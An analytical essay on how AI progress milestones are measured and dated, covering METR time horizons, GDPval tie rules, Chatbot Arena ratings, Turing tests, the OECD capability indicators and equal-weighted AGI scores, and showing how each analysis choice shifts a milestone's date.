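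### Five hours or sixty-six

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes such intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data thousands of times and refitting the curve each time, so the interval is wide if the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those are guesses, and that Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the benchmark.

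The top of the interval, 66 hours, is extrapolated from the curve, because no task took people more than 30 hours. An estimate that far out depends heavily on the curve's shape, as METR found when it corrected an error in March 2026.

The fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularization. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model near the end of the suite, a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened the horizon. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours before the correction.

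METR then tried other reasonable choices on the same data:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Without the tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise, without the public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

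Better results on easy tasks would shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. The model occasionally failed tasks of a few minutes, and a steep S-shaped curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them flattens the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

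Most of the drop without the public tasks comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. These tasks involve making something run faster or score higher, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The drop could also mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers to the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

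All the values in the table fall within the published interval, though the last one only just does. But if the milestone is an eight-hour working day, Opus 4.6 passes it in two of the five analyses, so whether AI reached it in February 2026 depends on choices that the data don't determine. Kwa similarly said in his January post for METR that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

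### Errors in the human times

METR's figure for a task's length may be quite inaccurate even when METR has timed people on the task. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When researchers estimate the length instead, the factor is four.

Such noise inflates recorded times at the top of the suite, because many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are actually shorter and were recorded as too long by chance. A model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, though METR warns that the method is very uncertain. When it instead treated every task over eight hours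 as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%.

Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. If somebody gives up after five hours, the task probably takes more than five hours, but METR's average ignores that attempt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28–47% longer. Counting every failure may overstate the models' horizons, though, because some people stopped out of boredom or to start a better-paid task. When Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to the people, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low for the same reason.

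METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler also carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 60-minute horizon could become 26 minutes or 2 hours 18 minutes.

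The doubling time, which is how long the frontier horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is largely because if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves up or down without changing slope. But the date at which it crosses a fixed horizon, such as eight hours, moves by about 1.2 doubling times.

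An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. For example, METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the available data can't rule out. Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which includes engineers' estimates of how long each fix should take. For the easiest fixes, those estimates were especially low compared with the times METR's contractors took. This shortened the weaker models' horizons most and made progress look faster.

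### Longer tasks that are hardly harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. For 29% of those tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

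This analysis replaces METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can rise at different speeds but can't fall. All 26 models share the curve. In a more detailed version, each task also has its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people ten minutes can differ in difficulty, though tasks from the same family tend to be similar.

The more detailed version also treats repeated attempts at a task differently from METR's fit, which assumes they are independent. If they were, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but in the data this happened in 83%. Six more attempts at the same task therefore add much less information than attempts at six new tasks.

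Difficulty for AI models rose fairly steadily with human working time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 25-minute task in this suite is barely harder for them than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

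Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curves predict better by hiding about a fifth of the task families at a time and forecasting the results on them. They used 12 scores, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. They compared their two methods with a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all models, which had already predicted better than the usual version. Both of their methods did better on all 12 scores. The gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

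The flat stretch makes some past milestones hard to date. Suppose an error in a model's results shifts its log-odds by 0.3. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling, the horizon changes by half a doubling, or about 40%. If the slope is only 0.15, the horizon changes by two doublings, a factor of four. A chart can therefore show fairly accurately when models passed a one-hour horizon, but much less accurately when they passed a ten-minute one.

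Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also gives each AI model a single ability score, similar to an ECI value. When stretched and shifted to fit METR's chart, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a measure of general ability on software tasks than as a measure of human working time.

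This concerns the level of each point and the spacing between points. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that release dates play no part in the fit. A model that solved no additional tasks would therefore get no longer horizon, however late it came out. This partly answers shash42's objection in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the S-shaped curve makes the trend almost automatic, because a new model that solves one more task will tend to continue it. But shash42 is right that a few successes near the top of the suite can greatly lengthen a model's horizon, since four RE-Bench tasks added nearly five hours to Opus 4.6's.

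The relationship between human working time and difficulty may also change for tasks longer than the present ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours or rise more steeply, and METR's straight line wouldn't show it. Similarly, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, finds that four different curves fit the past trend over time equally well.

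### Contractors and people who know the code

Nguyen and Fithian took it for granted that the human times measure something meaningful. Whether they do depends on who does the work. METR's contractors had relevant skills but had never seen the code, whereas most professionals work on projects they know.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference with a handful of real problems from METR's own software. The software's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One easy problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A harder one took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still required changes.

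Three AI models tried the same problems, and METR's staff scored the models' work as they would a colleague's. The models did about as well as expected if task length is measured by the contractor's time, but worse than expected if it is measured by the maintainer's. With so few problems this is only a rough check, but it supports METR's advice to read a two-hour task on its chart as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Going by the factor of 5 to 18, someone who knows the project might need only 7 to 24 minutes.

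Skill affects how long a task takes, even among newcomers to a project. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. He also says that averaging in the ordinary way would have raised the human times by about 25%. He argues that making such choices consistently matters most for measuring a trend. But consistency isn't enough to date a milestone such as "AI can do a day's work", because the date depends on which worker is the standard.

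### Beyond software

METR's tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. To see whether other skills follow the same pattern, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks from several fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes for screen work. Both were growing at a similar rate. Kwa attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception.

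Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with one doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. The results can help date a milestone for a particular kind of work, but they make it hard to give one date for "one-hour tasks" in general. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

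In some fields, human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but video length was a poor predictor of whether they would answer correctly, and METR doubts that time horizons make sense for such questions. Kwa mentions a similar puzzle in software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and models' success, although expensive jobs should take longer. Workers' ratings of AI on ordinary job tasks also show only a weak link between human time and AI success.

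Applying the method to an existing benchmark also requires human completion times, which few benchmarks have. *WeirdML Time Horizons* had language models estimate how long people would need for each task in WeirdML. The resulting doubling time of about five months is close to METR's. For the three tasks that also had a human estimate, the language models' estimates were much higher, so here too the trend is more trustworthy than the level.

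### Time horizons and the ECI

Few models have horizons on many different benchmarks, but the ECI covers mathematics, science and general knowledge as well as software. If the two scales agree, a horizon is informative about more than METR's own tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their original index tracked METR's horizons closely. The August 2026 ECI values can be set beside the January horizons:

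| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 214 minutes |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 23.8 points and the horizon doubled 5.9 times, so four ECI points correspond to about one doubling. At that rate, o3's ECI implies a horizon of about 130 minutes, and METR measured 121 minutes.

Newer models do better on both scales, so agreement over two and a half years is an easy test. Comparing models with similar ECI scores is a harder one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ECI of 146.9, almost the same as o3's, but on METR's original tasks its horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's with one scaffold and 2.1 times as long with the other. The intervals overlap, so some of the difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with Claude models' tendency to do better on software than their general score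 predicts. An ECI value therefore gives a horizon to within a factor of about two at best.

The estimate is much less precise for newer models. If the horizon doubles every four ECI points, Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 would mean a horizon of about 31 hours. The 90% interval for its ECI alone gives a range of 18 to 55 hours, all above the 16-hour limit of the suite the relation is based on.

People nevertheless use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's trend would predict.

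Some of the gap in Naam's ratios may come from extending the ECI relation beyond the data, and some from comparing people who know their company's code with contractors who don't. METR's factor of 5 to 18 between those groups could account for a large part of the gap, and the rest would have to come from differences in the work itself.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues list ways their tasks are easier than real ones. A program can score the tasks, they involve no other people, and their surroundings don't change unless the model changes them. Resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. To find out how much this matters, METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both.

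This suggests that messiness lowers the level of performance more than it slows the trend. The test is limited, however, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring. METR later found that success dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of a program scoring it. Kwa adds that developers can use anything a program can score for training, so such tasks will tend to overstate the models' ability. Consistent with that concern, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

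In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate jobs, because its test tasks are mostly software, require little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

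Epoch AI tested this gap in November 2026 by giving six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

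## Human judgement as the scale

There is no answer key for whether a report or a slide deck meets an employer's standard, so some charts use people's judgements as the vertical scale. These judgements range from a quick vote for the better of two answers to a panel's description of what AI can do. A milestone's date depends on what the judges compare a model with and which judgements count as success.

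### Votes between two answers

The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a user writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the more helpful answer. The site's operators turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

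R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and the 400 is a convention from chess. For a 100-point lead, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%.

| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with a second model in place of the benchmark. Two models that have not been compared directly can still be compared indirectly if both have been tested against the same other models.

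As with the ECI, only the differences between Arena ratings are informative, so a rating of 1,300 doesn't correspond to any level of writing or reasoning. The scale also has no marker for human performance, because people vote in the Arena but don't compete in it. A chart of Arena ratings can show that one model overtook another, but not when models began to write as well as a journalist.

Ratings also depend on what the voters ask. Suppose model A beats model B on 75% of programming prompts and 40% of all others. If 60% of prompts are about programming, A wins 61% of the votes and leads by 78 points. If only 30% are about programming, A wins 50.5% and leads by about 3 points, although neither model has changed. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

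The method works even when voters often disagree, because the average is precise with enough votes. If one model leads another by 100 points, the formula implies that 36% of votes go to the weaker model, so two randomly chosen votes on the pair match only 54% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from differences in taste, and some from the weaker model being better at some prompts.

Rising standards don't affect the comparison much either, because a voter who expects more in 2026 than in 2023 expects more of both answers. But since a vote only compares the two answers, it doesn't show whether either was any good.

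### Private tests before a public rating

A company can try several versions of a model in the Arena before it releases one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of favoured companies do this privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample. If a company tests ten versions and keeps the one with the best score, that version is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of models in the real Arena, and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

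The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and don't let the company report the highest score from its private tests. They also objected that the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck.

A rough calculation suggests that after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically shifts a rating by about 6 points. The luckiest of ten identical versions would then come out about 10 points too high. To gain 100 points from ten tries, a company would need versions whose ratings typically differ from their average by about 65 points, far more than chance alone would produce. Most of that gain would therefore reflect versions that voters really liked better.

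That supports part of the operators' objection, but the problem remains for a progress chart. A company with many private tests can pick the version that best suits Arena voters, so its rating will be higher than that of a company that has to guess, even if the two models are equally good at everything else.

### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with human professionals. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses, editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced for it. One task is to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii.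 The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's without being told which was which. Each model did every task three times and three judges assessed each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The judges could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes.

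The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals in just over half the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The difference matters to a chart maker who draws a line at 50%, because only the second statement puts models above it.

Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the judge preferred the model, 0 if the judge preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judges is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one judge picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

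Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because judges agree more often by chance when they mostly prefer one side. Judges preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and two judges choosing at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins half its comparisons, they would agree 50% of the time. Judges therefore agree least on models near the human line, where their verdicts decide the crossing date.

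Every model is compared with the same human work, so the results can't drift as freely as scores out of ten. The judges' standards may still change. Someone who has used AI at work for a year may notice faults that an earlier judge missed, or accept a style that once looked odd. Regrading some old models' work alongside each new model's would reveal such a shift. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models' work could eventually replace the human work in the comparison, which would keep the test useful but remove the human line from the chart.

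### How ties move the date of parity

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Thinking was its first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert. The claim rests on GDPval, where the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also gives results under two other rules:

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
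| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the share of ties, which rose from 3.3% for GPT-5 to 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. So of the 32-point rise in wins or ties, about 18 points came from extra ties and 14 from extra wins. The results without ties are close to those from counting each tie as half a win.

The *GDPval* poster for a 2026 conference puts parity at 50% and counts wins plus ties against it. That line is too low when ties are common. Suppose two equally good professionals tie in a share t of their comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a score of

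wins or ties = t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

When 21.1% of comparisons are ties and the score counts them with wins, a model equal to people would score 60.6%. A model could therefore score 55% and still lose to people more often than it beat them. Counting only clear wins makes the model look worse than it is, since a model equal to people would score just 39.5%.

GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%, whereas GPT-5 won 35.5% and lost 61.2%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was therefore the first OpenAI model to reach parity on GDPval, on 11 December 2025. This holds whether ties count fully, by half or not at all, as long as the parity line is adjusted to match.

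The date changes if the milestone is beating professionals outright in more than half of all comparisons. GPT-5.2 Thinking falls 0.2 percentage points short of half, while the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro passes it. On a chart without the Pro models, the next candidate is GPT-5.4, which won or tied 83.0% of comparisons according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. Even if it tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking (21.1%), it would have won about 62% outright.

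By April 2026, GDPval scores were well above all of these lines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table of professional benchmarks that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 doesn't include GDPval.

Parity here means parity on tasks that come with full instructions and need no conversation. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out more, GPT-5 did worse. Better instructions about checking and formatting its work raised its win rate by 5 points.

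A model can also produce usable work and still lose the comparison. Other professionals reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses and most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they preferred the model's work. If those shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its work was at least acceptable. On the same tasks, the milestone "AI does usable professional work" would then have an earlier date than "AI matches professionals".

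### What a manager would accept

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured usable work directly. They started from O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that an example was realistic and rated five models' answers to it, without being told that the answers came from AI.

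The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A 1 means that someone would have to start from scratch. Answers scored 4 to 6 are useful after editing, and those scored 7 to 9 need no edits. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 is average quality and a 9 is superior. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks and 41 models.

| Lowest score that counts as success | Share of answers that succeed |
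|---|---|
| 7, minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8, average quality | 50% |
| 9, superior quality | 27% |

One can convert the gaps between these pass marks into months or years of progress. In the study's first version, from March 2026, the success rate of leading models on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. That is a rise of about 0.5 a year in log-odds. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the log-odds by 0.42, or about ten months of progress at that rate. Raising it to 9 lowers them by 1.4, or nearly three years. These estimates are probably somewhat too long, because Mertens and colleagues found faster progress at the higher marks.

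Success depended much less on a task's length than in METR's tests. If models succeed at a task 60% of the time, their success rate on one that takes people ten times as long would be about 53% in this study and about 34% in METR's original data. Errors in the raters' estimates of task times could make length seem to matter less than it does. But to explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues find implausible. They think it more likely that the work itself differs, since METR's software tasks tend to have a definite right answer.

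Time horizons are a poor scale for this kind of work because success barely falls as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. The study's estimate of the doubling time for task length changed from 3.8 months in the first version to 2.7 months in the July version. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to chart the success rate. If the trend continues, they expect the success rate for most of these tasks to reach 88–97% by 2030 at the lowest pass mark and 78–91% at the highest.

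The study provides little evidence about agreement between judges. It has 12,078 examples with five answers each, so nearly every answer has a single rating. A strict rater and a lenient one might differ by a point or more, and one point separates a 60% success rate from 50%. Averaging over thousands of raters smooths out such differences but can't correct for leniency that all the raters share. Online workers also vary in care. Mertens and colleagues excluded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar signs.

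This design handles changing standards better than GDPval's. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, but people rated all of their answers between September 2025 and July 2026, so they judged older and newer models by the same standard. The drawback is that this standard is recent. A manager in 2023 might have been more impressed by the same answer, or more suspicious of it.

The tasks also suited language models because each included all the information it required and limited answers to 700 words. The study left out work that involves opening files, using other software or talking to colleagues. The chart's dates for "acceptable work" therefore apply only to short written answers to self-contained tasks.

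### Passing for a person

In a Turing test, the judge decides whether a conversation partner is human, rather than whether its work is good. Two studies by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, show how much the result depends on the rules. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then decided which it was. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes, and had to say which was the person.

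| Study | Partner | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, one partner | ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 22% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| | GPT-4 | 54% |
| | Real people | 67% |
| 2025, two partners | ELIZA | 23% |
| | GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |
| | GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| | Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| | GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |

In a Turing test where the judge talks to only one partner, the judge can call everyone human, and real people don't automatically score 100%. In a 2024 test, judges identified real people as human only 67% of the time. They took GPT-4 for human slightly more than half the time, so it passed if the pass mark is 50% but failed if the pass mark is the score of real people.

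When judges choose which of two partners is human, each vote for the machine is a vote against the person. The two pass marks therefore become a single mark of 50%, the score at which judges can't tell the partners apart. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Llama's 56% was too close to 50% to show that it did better or worse than people.

The persona, a prompt telling the model to play a particular kind of person, raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Without it, no model in the study passes the 50% mark. This is another case of elicitation, but for a skill that models don't show by default, because developers train them to be helpful assistants and to say that they are AI. A milestone such as "AI can pass for a person" should arguably allow the persona, but "People can't tell a chatbot from a person" shouldn't if it refers to chatbots as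 companies supply them.

Alan Turing suggested a lower mark in 1950. He predicted that the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would succeed at least 30% of the time. By that mark, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed in the 2024 study, and GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 even without a persona. The date of passing is therefore 2024 at the latest by Turing's mark, or by the 50% mark with one partner. By the 50% mark with two partners, it is 2025 with a persona and later than 2025 without one.

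Judges in these Turing tests disagree almost as much as possible. If 54% of judges call GPT-4 human, two judges chosen at random give the same verdict about half the time. This is expected when a machine passes, because judges who can't tell people from machines can only guess.

Judges could become harder to fool as they get used to chatbots, which would make the milestone date later. ELIZA offers a rough check, because the program doesn't improve. It scored 22% in the first study and 23% in the second. But the rules changed between the studies, and a judge who has learned to recognise the style of modern chatbots wouldn't necessarily treat ELIZA differently.

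### Levels written by experts

Judges can also assess AI as a whole, without comparing individual answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a scheme for this in June 2025. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* covers nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each ability has a five-level scale, with full human equivalence at the top. A companion report, written by 32 experts and reviewed by another 25, gives the technical basis.

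Each level has a short description of what AI systems at that level can do "accurately and consistently", in the words of the OECD's summary. To rate a system, experts have to decide whether the evidence shows that it meets the description. A benchmark score helps only to the extent that the benchmark tests the ability described. A 90% score on MMLU is good evidence of broad knowledge, weaker evidence of reading long documents, and almost no evidence of writing well. The experts must also decide how many failures "consistently" allows. They could disagree about whether a model that writes nine sound reports and invents a source in the tenth meets the description.

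The OECD rated the best systems at level 3 of 5 on its language scale. By then, models had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE and the expert baseline on MMLU, so a chart of benchmark scores would have shown language ability at or above human level. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test particular tasks, while the top of the OECD scale requires reliable performance across the full range of human language ability.

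Such a rating is hard to use for dating milestones. According to the OECD's account of the method, experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, so a rating of 3 shows that AI had reached that level by then, but not when it did so. A model can improve for a long time without moving up a level, and the levels may not be evenly spaced. A single agreed level also hides disagreement among the experts, since a published 3 could come from a group that all chose 3 or from one split between 3 and 4.

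Fixed descriptions should keep the standard steady between rounds of ratings, but experts still have to interpret words such as "consistently", and they may do so more strictly once they have seen better systems. The OECD also released the indicators in beta and invited suggested changes. If it rewrites a level, it will have to re-rate older systems before anyone can draw a curve through both rounds.

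### Ten abilities with equal weights

Expressing expert judgement as a percentage makes it look more precise. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results.

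| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points, and 10 of those came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as remembering a conversation from the previous day.

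Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally in order to reward breadth. Other weights are easy to defend. Someone interested in office work might count knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning double. GPT-5's points in those four abilities add 36 to its 57, and the maximum rises from 100 to 140, so its score becomes 93/140, or 66%. The same method gives these results for other choices:

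| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count double | 32% | 66% |
| The three memory abilities count double | 25% | 50% |
| Vision and hearing left out | 34% | 59% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 with any of these weights, but its score ranges from 50% to 90% depending on which are used. It would cross a line drawn at 60% in two of the five versions. An average also lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, every ability would be necessary and both models would score zero.

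The points also rest on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, rather than an automatic test. They award mostly whole points, so a single decision about whether GPT-5 can reason about images is worth up to 2% of the total. Two careful assessors could disagree on several such decisions, but the published total has no error bar.

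The standard is fixed at a well-educated adult, which can date a milestone surprisingly early. GPT-4 got all three points available for writing, where one sample task is to write a paragraph on the benefits of exercise. By this scheme, AI could write as well as an educated adult in 2023. On GDPval, judges preferred the work of GPT-4o, a later model, to a professional's only one time in eight, and OpenAI's models didn't reach parity until December 2025. GDPval tests much more than prose, but the gap of more than two years shows that saying AI "writes well" means little without a stated standard.

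### Pupils and students

People often describe progress more loosely, by comparing models with people at different stages of education. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD.

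Altman and Aschenbrenner disagree by about one stage of education on both GPT-3 and GPT-4, so AI reached high-school level in 2020 by Altman's account and in 2023 by Aschenbrenner's. Neither comparison includes a test that could show who is right.

Rating an AI model by school stage also works only if abilities develop together. A student who can do university mathematics can normally read a clock and remember last week's lesson. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI* and none for storing new memories, so no single school year describes it.

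## Which date a model is given

Most charts date GPT-4 to March 2023, when OpenAI released it, but the model had finished training in August 2022. So the horizontal axis of a progress chart involves a choice too. A model has at least five possible dates:

| Date | What has happened by then |
|---|---|
| Training finished | The model exists inside the company |
| Result announced | The public has heard about a score |
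| Public release | Customers can use the model |
| Test run | Someone has obtained the score on the chart |
| Result published | Outsiders can plot it |

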